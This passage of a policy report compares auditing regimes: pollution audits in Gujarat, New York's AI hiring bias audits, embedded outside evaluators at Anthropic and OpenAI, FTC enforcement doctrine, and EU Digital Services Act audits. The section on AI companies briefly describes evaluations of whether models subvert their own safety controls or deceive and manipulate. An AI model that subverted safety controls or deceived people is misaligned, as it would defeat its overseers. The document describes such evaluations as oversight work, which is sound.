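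Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some plants under the old system, which made it possible to check the auditors' readings there. The legal limit for particles in boiler smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic meter, and the table shows the share of readings between 75% and 100% of that limit.

| | Auditors' readings | Colleges' readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
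| New system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the particle limit, but the colleges found that 59% were above it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. A false figure just under the limit cost auditors little money to produce and was unlikely to attract attention.

The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants where they had been assigned at random. So the improvement did not come just from replacing bad auditors with good ones. But the remaining gap between 39% and 14% shows that some false reporting continued.

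About six months after the last audit, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants under the old system contributed a lot to the estimate, which falls to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues argue that those readings were genuine.

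The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, because the reductions came mainly from the dirtiest plants. Those plants had the strongest reason to cut pollution, since the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. It could have a plant's electricity or water cut off, and had done so to about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the new features as a package, so their experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Auditors' reported readings jumped when pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that the incentive helped by itself, but this evidence is weaker because everyone in the new system got the incentive at the same time.

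### When there is nothing to re-measure

Random assignment and central payment would work for any property, because neither requires anyone to know the correct answer. A city could collect a fee from employers, assign them auditors at random and pay the auditors itself. Employers could then no longer shop for a lenient firm, and an auditor could publish a low ratio or resist pressure from a vendor without losing the client.

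Without agreed criteria, though, an assigned auditor still has to choose what to measure, so one employer might get a strict auditor and another a lenient one by luck instead of by shopping. Random assignment would at least let the city see how much results depend on the auditor. Nobody can currently separate differences between auditors from differences between their clients, but if two auditors each examined many randomly assigned employers and one reported much higher ratios, the auditors would be the likely explanation.

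Re-measurement is harder to apply to bias audits. Gujarat's colleges could visit the same chimney and measure the same particles against a legal limit. A second auditor could recalculate an impact ratio from the employer's full records. If the law specified which records belong in the audit, this would expose selectively chosen records, guessed demographics and arithmetical errors, but it would not show whether the ratio is a good measure of bias.

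If the law requires an audit for "bias" or "catastrophic risk" without specifying how to measure it, two competent auditors can examine the same system and disagree in good faith. The second opinion then shows that the answer depends on the auditor, but not which auditor is wrong.

Paying auditors for accuracy carries over least well to properties that lack agreed definitions. If auditors' pay depended on agreeing with a second auditor, they would earn most by predicting the other's opinion. They might all adopt the same convenient method, and their agreement would look like reliability. It would be safer to tie pay to facts others can check, such as whether the auditor ran the tests it reported and whether someone else can reproduce the figures.

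Gujarat's success also depended on the regulator. More honest reports led to cleaner plants because there were limits and penalties, whereas New York sets no limit on impact ratios. The new system did not make more plants submit audits, however. Around 30% of plants in each group submitted none in a given year, many claiming that the requirement did not apply to them. Better incentives for auditors would not help New York with employers who make the same claim.

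### Evaluators inside AI companies

Developers of the most capable AI models have recently begun to let outside evaluators work in their offices. These evaluators get far more access than New York's auditors do, but the developers still choose who evaluates them.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had begun work with "employee-like" access. Six METR employees can use Anthropic's equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

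Anthropic compared the METR team to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. The comparison is accurate about access but not about authority, because bank examiners work for the state and banks can't choose them.

The first results show how much redaction can matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 5, 2026) assesses how much AI is speeding up the company's own AI research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

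METR had also secured the right to disclose that evidence was redacted and whether its findings depended on it. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, whereas job seekers in New York don't know when a bias audit has left out rows. But readers still have to trust METR's interpretation of the evidence. Financial auditors also keep most of their evidence private, but their readers know which accounting rules they applied. There is no comparable rule for measuring how much AI speeds up research, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Because the measure is unsettled, readers have more need to see the evidence than they would in a financial audit.

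OpenAI's arrangement is narrower, with each assessor working within an agreed scope. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, names four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The protocols also cover disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

The scopes differ a good deal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' safety controls during training, testing and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behavior. Apollo has the right to explain publicly the conditions and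 limits of its work, which should help readers avoid mistaking a narrow assessment for a finding that the models are safe in general.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that the pilot fell short of the promise, but praised the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to do it.

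Because these arrangements are voluntary, evaluators depend on the company even if they take no money from it. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. But an organization whose work requires unreleased models could lose access to them if the company doesn't invite it back. METR's willingness to publicize the redactions suggests that the risk of losing access has not kept it quiet so far. A law could reduce this risk by guaranteeing access and letting someone other than the developer choose the evaluator. Illinois has now written rules on who may audit a developer.

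Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reported. Her company is in early talks with Anthropic about evaluation. Apollo and Transluce will both examine how well OpenAI's tests detect misbehavior, so their reports may come closer to Gujarat's second measurement than anything in New York. If the two disagree, there is no agreed measurement to show which is wrong.

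## What a regulator can prove and punish

Under Local Law 144, DCWP can punish a missing audit, summary or notice, but not a low impact ratio. Before it can fine anyone, it also has to prove several other facts, and the employer or its vendor holds most of the evidence.

### From complaint to penalty

DCWP asks people who complain to give details of the job, the name and type of the tool, any notice they received and an explanation of the suspected violation. An applicant who received no notice is unlikely to know that a tool exists, let alone its name, so applicants have the least information to put in a complaint when an employer ignores the law completely. Even a proper notice only has to tell applicants that the employer will use such a tool and which qualifications and characteristics it will assess.

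If DCWP pursues the complaint, it can bring a case before the city's Office of Administrative Trials and Hearings, where an agency must show that its allegations are more likely true than not. It would need to prove most of the following:

| What DCWP must prove | Where the evidence is | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The software predicts or classifies, and a computer helped choose the inputs and their weights | The vendor's technical documents | Expertise |
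| The employer relied on the output enough to "substantially assist or replace" its own discretion | Company policies, software settings, recruiters' habits | The definition, unless the weights are written down |
| The job or the employment agency has the required link to the city | The job advertisement | Very little |
| The tool had no valid audit from the past year | The audit report, if there is one | Very little if no audit exists, but a poor audit raises the question of criteria |
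| The summary was missing from the website, or candidates got no notice | Web pages and e-mails | Establishing the dates |

DCWP can get this evidence more easily than a job seeker can, because its commissioner can issue subpoenas (WilmerHale, *Don’t Try This in New York City*, 2026). DCWP could use one to find out whether an employer rejects everyone who scores below 60. A subpoena helps much less when a recruiter weighed the score informally.

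Local Law 144 doesn't require employers to keep records of how they use a tool, but DCWP has sought record-keeping elsewhere. Its *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026) includes a plan to make food delivery services keep records showing that they comply with limits on their fees. A similar requirement for employers might cover their cut-offs and how often recruiters depart from the tool's ranking. These records would not settle every case, but they would give DCWP some evidence to examine.

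An employer that uses a covered tool for 30 days without an audit owes up to $500 for the first day and between $500 and $1,500 for each of the other 29, for a total of up to $44,000. Missing notices could cost far more, because the New York City Council made each failure to notify a candidate a separate violation. Under a literal reading of the law, an employer that had already committed a first violation and then failed to notify 1,000 candidates would owe at least $500,000, although a single notice on its website could have met the requirement for all of them.

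The city's lawyers can also ask a court to order an employer to comply. The applicant gets none of the penalty. Local Law 144 preserves any right she already has to sue but does not expressly create a new one. DCWP refers discrimination claims to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

### Two complaints and twelve phone calls

In a December 2025 review, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli, whose office audits government agencies, called DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 ineffective. DCWP had received two complaints in two years, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

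The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint system by making 12 calls to 311, the city's telephone line for information and complaints. Only three calls reached DCWP, and operators sent eight callers to the state labor department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one operator told the caller to take the complaint to the employer accused of the violation. Their post is on the blog of DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits under the law.

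With a sample of only 12, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 95%. But misrouting alone cannot explain why there were so few complaints. If only a quarter of complaints reached DCWP, the two it received would mean about eight were attempted in two years, still very few for a city of more than eight million people. A better explanation is that few applicants know when an employer has broken this law.

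DCWP treated the small number of complaints as a mildly good sign. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) told the city council in June 2025 that DCWP had not received a significant number of complaints and would continue its "education-first approach". The agency later told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That was true, but under null compliance there would be little such evidence however many employers broke the law.

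### One problem or seventeen

DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies whose published audits had been collected by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. It found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, though some may have been at the same company.

Timko and Schmidt list four subjects of the potential violations: the quality of the audit, the auditor's independence, the data and methods, and the public posting. These depend on definitions to very different degrees. Anyone can check whether a posted summary includes a date or a number of applicants. DCWP's rule also has fairly precise tests of independence, although a reviewer may need to ask about the auditor's financial interests. Clear rules cover only some choices of data and methods. An auditor who guesses applicants' sex from their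 names has broken one, but an auditor who feeds random scores into the calculation probably hasn't. A reviewer has even less basis for judging the quality of an audit as a whole.

DCWP's review also seems to have been careless. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that DCWP did not use its own Enforcement Workbook, the formal procedure for such reviews, or consult the city's Office of Technology and Innovation about potential violations. If the required date of first use were missing as often among these 32 companies as in Gerchick and colleagues' collection, about 27 of them would have had this fault. The samples are not identical, and some dates may have been elsewhere on the employers' websites, but a careful check against the rule should still have found far more than one problem, and perhaps more than 17.

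Unclear criteria probably explain only a small part of the gap. They matter more for proving the violations, which the Comptroller called "potential", because an employer accused of having a poor-quality audit could ask which standard it had failed to meet.

DCWP was careless partly because it was short of staff. Mayuga testified that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources. She also called the bias audit novel and said it was an "undefined concept" when the council passed the law. With more staff, DCWP could have routed the calls properly, used the workbook and checked the dates, but it still could not have measured how much weight a recruiter gave a score. It could have written a rule defining acceptable test data at any time.

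Both reviews also started from companies that had posted something, so the 32 could not have included the most serious case, an employer using a covered tool with no audit. The Comptroller suggested looking for such employers through discrimination cases and complaints to federal agencies about hiring software.

DCWP declined to create a process for finding violations that doesn't rely on complaints. It also declined to study why complaints were so rare or to investigate all of the potential violations, though it might look at some. Of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, it accepted ten in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints from start to finish, check whether audits are renewed each year, consult the technology office, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. The interviews and demonstrations could help most in determining whether the law covers a tool, because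 an investigator who watches a recruiter at work can see how the recruiter uses the score.

### A tougher agency

DCWP made those promises just before its leadership changed. In January 2026 Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), became commissioner under Mayor Zohran Mamdani and quickly took a harder line.

Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) lists a lawsuit to shut down a food delivery company, a settlement of more than $5 million with other delivery platforms, and a judgment that included over $2.2 million in civil penalties against an employment agency. In one week of February, DCWP carried out inspections across the city and sent compliance notices to more than 270 employment agencies (DCWP 2026). NYC CLC's *Mamdani Administration Recovers $2.3 Million for Workers in Major Labor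 Rights Crackdown* reports that four companies agreed to pay $2.1 million to more than 1,600 workers and $218,000 in penalties and costs under the city's laws on work schedules and time off.

None of these cases was brought under Local Law 144. DCWP does not appear to have announced any penalty under the law by early December 2026, more than three years after enforcement began. The Comptroller described past enforcement actions as rare and poorly documented, so some may have ended without a fine.

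The contrast is useful because the same agency, under the same commissioner, has penalized violations of other workplace laws. Under those laws, an investigator can compare a schedule or a payslip with a fixed requirement, and workers know when they have been underpaid. Definitions can't explain all of the difference, because the new leadership also chose its priorities, and hiring software was not an early one.

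Enforcement may increase. WilmerHale reported in November that DCWP had a bigger budget, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division, and advised companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* describes Levine's AI strategy as emphasizing enforcement of existing laws. But compliance firms and lawyers have services to sell, so their predictions of fines deserve some caution. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post, bases its title on the Comptroller's criticism, not on any fine.

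Claims that DCWP amended the rule in June 2026 appear to be false. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, the city's record of the rule, still showed only the version effective from July 2023 in July 2026. In August, the agency's public page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, linked to the same rule. DCWP's regulatory agenda for the year to June 2027, which also includes several rules due in May and June 2026, lists none on hiring tools. The city council did pass *Local Law 25 of 2026*, which orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect city employees but does not change the bias audit.

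### How vague a punishable rule can be

Even a well-staffed agency cannot punish a company for breaking a rule it had no way of understanding. American courts derive this limit, called fair notice, from the constitutional guarantee of due process. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Supreme Court explained that people should know what the law requires so they can act accordingly, and that officials need precise rules so they do not enforce the law arbitrarily. Courts tolerate more vagueness in business regulation than in criminal law.

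Two federal appeals court cases about data security show the limits of what a regulator can prove and punish. The FTC Act bans "unfair" practices without mentioning computers. Congress later added that a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

Hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham's systems three times in 2008 and 2009. The FTC alleged that they took payment card data from more than 619,000 customers, causing at least $10.6 million in fraud. It also alleged that Wyndham had used easily guessed passwords, stored card data in readable text and failed to put firewalls at critical points. Wyndham argued that the agency had never issued rules telling companies what security they needed. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), the Third Circuit let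 the case proceed. It reasoned that Wyndham was not entitled to a detailed code as long as it could foresee that a court might find its conduct unfair under the statute. The court thought Wyndham should have foreseen this after the second break-in.

*LabMD v. FTC*, decided by the Eleventh Circuit in 2018, arose after an employee of a medical laboratory installed file-sharing software on a work computer, which exposed a file with personal details of about 9,300 patients. The FTC ordered LabMD to set up a security program "reasonably designed" to protect such information. The court assumed that the laboratory's poor security had been unfair, but still held the order unenforceable.

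To follow its reasoning, suppose the FTC later asks a judge to punish LabMD for disobeying the order. The FTC's expert testifies that a reasonable program would include a certain safeguard, and LabMD's expert disagrees. The order doesn't mention the safeguard, so the judge cannot find that LabMD violated it by omitting the safeguard. If the judge adds the safeguard to the order, the same dispute arises over the next one, and the judge ends up managing the company's data security.

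The two decisions are compatible because Wyndham faced a claim about specific things it had already done, some of them bad by almost any standard, while LabMD faced an open-ended order about its future conduct, with penalties for disobeying it. Neither ruling binds New York's administrative judges, and other courts may be more tolerant of broad orders than the Eleventh Circuit. Together, though, the rulings suggest that when a property is undefined, a regulator can probably punish a company that was ordered to audit for bias and did nothing. It will struggle to punish one that chose a defensible but weak method, or to enforce an order to "conduct a reasonable bias audit".

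Local Law 144 mostly gives employers fair notice, because DCWP defined the formula. An employer that posts no ratios, or whose auditor puts the wrong group in the denominator, can't complain of unfair surprise. An employer that used invented test scores has a much better defense, because DCWP explained in its guidance that it set no requirements for test data "to allow for flexibility".

After *LabMD*, the FTC made its orders more specific. In January 2020 Andrew Smith, then its director of consumer protection, explained that new data security orders required particular safeguards, such as staff training, access controls and encryption. The orders also required outside assessors to identify the evidence behind their conclusions and gave the FTC power to approve the assessors. The agency could do this without a complete definition of "reasonable security" because it could list the steps it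 wanted from one company at a time.

A regulator can also give notice by writing a rule first. DCWP has to do so before it can challenge a business practice as "unconscionable" under the city's consumer protection law. WilmerHale reports that a bill introduced on November 12, 2026, and backed by Levine and Mamdani, would let DCWP act without a rule. That would be quicker, but companies would have more reason to argue that they could not have known what was forbidden.

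### Holding companies to their own words

Deception law avoids some of these problems because it holds a company to its own claims, so nobody has to decide in advance how safe or unbiased a product should be. Under FTC policy since 1983, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is important enough to affect their choices. A company must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim about its product before making it.

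The FTC applied this to bias in 2024. IntelliVision had advertised its facial recognition software as having "zero gender or racial bias". The FTC alleged that the company lacked evidence for this claim, and that the software's error rates in government tests varied with people's sex and region of birth. IntelliVision settled and agreed not to make such claims without reliable testing. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, supported the case but wrote separately that unequal error rates are not necessarily bias. He reasoned that a company that leaves "bias" undefined in its advertising must be able to support the claim under every meaning that reasonable customers might give the word.

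Under this approach, a company is worse off if its own claims leave a term undefined, though it usually benefits when a law does. A vendor that promises "no bias" in a hiring tool may have to prove this under several definitions, which is rarely possible because they conflict. A careful vendor would instead make a narrow claim that others could check, such as an impact ratio of at least 0.8 among last year's applicants for nursing jobs.

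The FTC is now investigating developers of frontier AI models under the same law. CBS News reported that the agency had confirmed subpoenaing Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law ("FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents", October 2026). The agency reportedly sought documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that it had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands ("The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe", October 2026). Anthropic has warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design.

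The FTC has not published a complaint, and an investigation does not establish that anyone broke the law. But an agency would need internal records of incidents to test a company's public statements about safety. If a developer had announced that it monitored all of its internal agents, for example, the FTC could check whether it did without deciding how much monitoring is enough. The investigation covers unfair practices as well as deceptive ones. A claim that a company's safeguards were unfairly weak would again raise the question from *Wyndham* of whether the company could have foreseen that they fell short.

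Deception law has large gaps. An employer misleads nobody if it makes no public claim about its hiring software, or if it honestly posts an impact ratio of 0.33. If regulators punish only false claims, companies also have a reason to replace specific promises with phrases like "we take safety seriously", which are too vague to be false. A legislature can limit this by requiring companies to publish specific statements, as some frontier AI laws do.

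It also protects mainly the people who rely on a claim. Vendors make their fairness claims to employers, and rejected applicants may never see them. The city's own deception law is narrower still, since it covers only the sale or rental of consumer goods and services, not job applications. Similarly, someone harmed by a dangerous AI model may never have used it or read its developer's policies.

Promises about the future are harder to enforce than claims about the present. If a developer promises to stop training a model if it reaches some level of danger, and later changes its mind, the FTC may have to show that the promise was misleading when the company made it. Claims about properties that nobody can measure are also hard to enforce. The agency could show that a developer had no good evidence for calling a model "honest", but it could not easily show that the model was dishonest.

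Finally, the penalties often come late. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, and in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court removed the power the agency had most often used to recover consumers' money in court. A first case therefore usually ends with an order that forbids similar claims, and the company is fined only if it breaks the order. An order not to misstate a tool's impact ratio is precise enough to enforce, but an order to keep a model "reasonably safe" would be too vague, like the one in *LabMD*.

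## How auditors handled open-ended duties in EU platform law

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online platforms, makes clear who must be audited, which researchers in New York could not determine. The European Commission, the EU's executive, publicly designates the services that need an annual audit, and those services must publish the results. But many of the DSA's duties are far more open-ended than calculating an impact ratio. Large platforms must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their services, such as harm to children, public debate or fundamental rights, and the law doesn't say how much risk is acceptable.

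### Who needs an audit, and against what

The Commission designates platforms and search engines that average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Rijo (2026) writes in *Explaining VLOP* that designation depends on size and does not imply wrongdoing, and lists ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox among the services that have now crossed the threshold.

Outsiders can therefore work out who owes an audit and roughly when. The accountancy firm KPMG, itself a DSA auditor, noted in its *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) that the shopping platform Temu had published no audit by December 2025. Temu may still have been within its deadline. The audited period starts four months after the Commission notifies a service of its designation, and the auditor has a year from then to finish. According to the official summary on EUR-Lex, the service then has three months to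 publish. The Commission designated Temu on May 31, 2024, so its deadline fell around the end of December 2025.

Article 34 of the DSA requires platforms to assess their systemic risks "diligently" every year and before they launch any feature likely to have a "critical impact" on those risks. Article 35 requires them to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to reduce the risks. Under Article 37, each platform must hire an independent auditor to check its compliance with these duties and many narrower ones. Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes* counts 178 obligations in all.

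The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the audit procedure. For every obligation, the auditor must reach a conclusion with reasonable assurance, the higher of the two levels that financial auditors use. The conclusion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and a single negative makes the overall opinion negative. An auditor who cannot reach reasonable assurance must explain why.

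Unless the overall opinion is positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures, and the platform has a month to respond with an "implementation report". The platform can reject a recommendation if it explains why. The audit firm Forvis Mazars complained that the Commission's draft did not specify whether the auditor should check the implementation report.

The Commission left the open-ended terms undefined and told auditors to base their audit criteria on the "benchmarks" that the platform uses to monitor its own compliance. If a platform meets its benchmark but the auditor has reservations about the benchmark, the conclusion should be "positive with comments". According to Deloitte, many audit firms and platforms had asked for this approach, and the Commission removed any suggestion that auditors could substitute their own criteria.

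### Whose definition the auditor used

The first 19 services published their audits in late 2024. Three accountancy firms, EY, KPMG and Deloitte, had done 17 of them.

According to Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, when EY audited Facebook, it agreed with the platform's owner, Meta, not to give opinions on legal interpretation, and it let Meta define ambiguous terms. For its audit criteria, EY copied the text of the law and added "Management's definition" where Meta had one.

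The DSA requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content. Facebook's lowest threshold for this was seven violations in a year, which led to a 24-hour block. An auditor who checked only whether Facebook followed its own definition could have reached the same conclusion if the threshold had been seventy. Holznagel found no case in which EY interpreted the law for itself or called one of Meta's definitions inadequate.

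Holznagel argues that auditors can use a platform's benchmarks as units of measurement but not to decide what the law means, because Article 37 requires an audit of compliance with the DSA, not with the platform's reading of it. That seems the better interpretation of the statute, but the Commission's rules made EY's approach easy to defend.

Auditors also tested the same duties in very different ways. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, compared the first reports on four social media platforms:

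| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the platform recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options | Checked that the options existed and were easy to reach | Could not determine whether the options worked throughout the period |
| Show no ads based on profiling to users who are minors with "reasonable certainty" | Reported validating how YouTube sorts minors from adults, but gave no accuracy figure | Accepted the age that users state | Gave no opinion on the wider duty to protect minors |
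| Target no ads by profiling with sensitive data, such as health or religion | Checked that advertisers could not select such categories | Noted that the data controller was contractually responsible for the data | Tested whether the system blocked ads with forbidden keywords |

In the second row, the choice of definition can determine whether Facebook complies. If a 13-year-old tells Facebook that she is 20, then by Meta's definition Facebook is not reasonably certain that she is a minor, and it can show her ads based on profiling. Under a definition that also considered her behavior on the platform, those ads might break the rule.

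EY audited both YouTube and Meta, so the audits differed within one firm as well as between firms. Solarova and colleagues also noticed that auditors who admitted the limits of their evidence reached less favorable conclusions, while those who made vaguer claims of verification passed the platforms. This pattern would give auditors a reason to say less about their doubts, but it comes from only four reports, and the confidential versions may contain tests that the public ones omit.

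Missing criteria can also hide a problem that others have already noticed. Large platforms must offer at least one recommendation system that does not profile the user. Campaigners had complained that Facebook and Instagram returned users to the profiled feed after they had chosen this option. According to Holznagel, EY did not mention this as a problem and had set no criterion requiring the choice to last.

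Auditors sometimes responded differently to the same fact. Platforms must cooperate with independent bodies that settle users' disputes, but the Commission had not yet published its list of these bodies. According to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025), the auditor of the fashion retailer Zalando gave no opinion on this duty. Other auditors left it out of their audits or gave a positive opinion because the platform had prepared as far as it could.

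### Declining to give an opinion

Auditors left the biggest gaps in areas the Commission was already investigating. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, traces this to guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry body whose members include EY, KPMG, Deloitte and BDO. The group advised auditors that they should often withhold a conclusion on a duty under investigation, because the Commission might have important evidence they had not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them.

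In the first round, auditors gave no conclusion on the main systemic-risk duties of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. For Facebook, EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions, although it reported that Meta had cooperated fully. Holznagel finds no basis in Article 37 for withholding these conclusions. Someone else may know more than the auditor in any audit, and an investigation is a reason to examine compliance more closely.

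EY's reports also contain a broader disclaimer that the firm gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of the platforms' algorithms, partly because algorithms may not work as intended. KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their reports on TikTok and LinkedIn. Recommendation algorithms are one of the main ways a platform could create systemic risks, so the disclaimers exclude much of what a reader would want to know.

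FTI Consulting, which audited X (formerly Twitter), gave conclusions despite an open investigation, and was the only first-round auditor to reach negative ones on systemic risks. According to Albert, FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendations, moderation and advertising affected those risks. X said it had assessed the risks from its use of data in a separate document, but never produced it. X also treated its policy of showing borderline posts to fewer people, instead of removing them, purely as a safeguard. FTI expected it to consider whether leaving them up created risks too.

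Even a vague duty usually has a few parts that an auditor can check. FTI could reach its conclusions about X without deciding how much systemic risk is too much, because the DSA lists factors that every assessment must cover and X had skipped some of them.

X refused to follow FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the investigation and uncertainty about what the law required. It then replaced FTI with BDO, which followed the industry guidance and withheld its conclusions on the duties under investigation. The DSA lets platforms choose their own auditors, much as New York lets employers choose theirs.

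KPMG found that, in the second round of audits, BDO gave X a negative overall opinion because of the number of investigations, even though it reached no negative conclusion on any single obligation. Facebook and Instagram, for the same reason, received no overall opinion. BDO's opinion does not seem to fit the Commission's rules, which require at least one negative conclusion for a negative overall opinion.

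### What the counts show

By KPMG's count, 16 of the 19 services in the first round of audits received a negative overall opinion, one received a positive opinion with comments, and two received no overall opinion. In the second round, 19 of 23 services received a negative opinion. Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments, and only Stripchat, a pornographic webcam site, received a fully positive one.

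These overall opinions say little, because one failure is enough for a negative. In the second round, 6% of conclusions on single obligations were negative. Suppose an auditor checks 80 obligations, each with a 6% chance of a negative conclusion independent of the others. The chance of a negative overall opinion is then

1 − 0.94^80 ≈ 0.99

A platform that neglects children's safety and one that sends some of its notices late can therefore receive the same opinion.

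The conclusions on individual obligations are more informative. Between the two rounds, the share of negative conclusions fell from 11% to 6% and the share of positive ones rose from 72% to 79%. KPMG calls this a steady improvement, but its percentages exclude obligations on which the auditor withheld a conclusion. When BDO reached no conclusion on obligations where FTI had given X a negative one, the figures would have improved even if X had changed nothing.

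The results also depend on how precise the duty is. For systemic risk, auditors reached these conclusions in the second round:

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative or no conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify and assess systemic risks | 32% | 45% | 23% |
| Consider the listed factors that influence them | 41% | 36% | 23% |
| Keep the supporting documents | 87% | 9% | 4% |
| Reduce the risks | 30% | 43% | 26% |

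Keeping documents is the only one of these duties that an auditor can check without much judgment, and the only one that most platforms passed without comment. On the broad duties, auditors mostly gave a pass with remarks, and less than 10% of conclusions were negative. By contrast, 43% of conclusions were negative on the much more concrete duty to tell people promptly what the platform decided about content they reported and how to challenge the decision. Platforms may be worse at sending notices than at managing risks to society, but it is also much easier to prove that a notice failed to mention the right to appeal than that a risk assessment was not diligent.

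Auditors could pass platforms on the broad duties so often because they mainly examined procedures. Albert, who reviewed all 19 first-round reports, found that auditors checked whether platforms had a documented process and had linked each risk to some measure against it. At least three auditors recommended clearer internal policies on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment. None of the three said that a particular launch should have had an assessment, a judgment that would have required deciding what counts as a "critical impact".

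The audit firms complained about the benchmarks too. After the first round of audits, KPMG reported that many platforms had set benchmarks that were ambiguous or hard to audit. After the second, it attributed the many comments on the systemic risk duties to their "broad and subjective interpretation" and called for more guidance. These complaints are fair, but the firms were among those who had asked the Commission to base the criteria on the platforms' benchmarks.

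### When the Commission looked for itself

In the first half of 2026, the Commission reached preliminary findings that Stripchat, the only platform with a fully positive audit, had breached the DSA, as had Pornhub and two other pornography sites. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), a post for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, reports that the Commission criticized the sites' risk assessments and their reliance on users to declare their own age. Stripchat can still contest the findings. If they stand, it will have failed to meet two of the law's most open-ended duties.

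FTI had been stricter with Pornhub, another pornography site that it also audits. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that FTI's latest audit rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. FTI rejected Pornhub's argument that checking every visitor's age would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. Both sites relied on self-declared age, but Pornhub failed its 2025 audit and the other site passed.

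In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors, and Scott and Jahangir found that most companies now measure themselves against them. The guidelines should make it harder for a platform to set itself a lenient benchmark. But FTI first failed Pornhub in an audit year that mostly preceded the guidelines, so a willing auditor could reach a firm conclusion without them.

The Commission's final decisions on systemic risk show what auditors might have done. In May 2026 it fined Temu €200 million for an inadequate risk assessment. According to *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026), Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service. The Commission had an independent organization buy and test products from Temu. A very high percentage of the chargers failed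 basic safety tests, and many baby toys contained illegal levels of chemicals or parts that could choke a child.

The Commission did not need a general definition of systemic risk to assess Temu's claims. It chose one risk, illegal products, measured it, and compared the result with what Temu had claimed. An auditor could do the same. It would be harder for a risk like harm to public debate, which an auditor cannot measure by buying products and having a laboratory test them.

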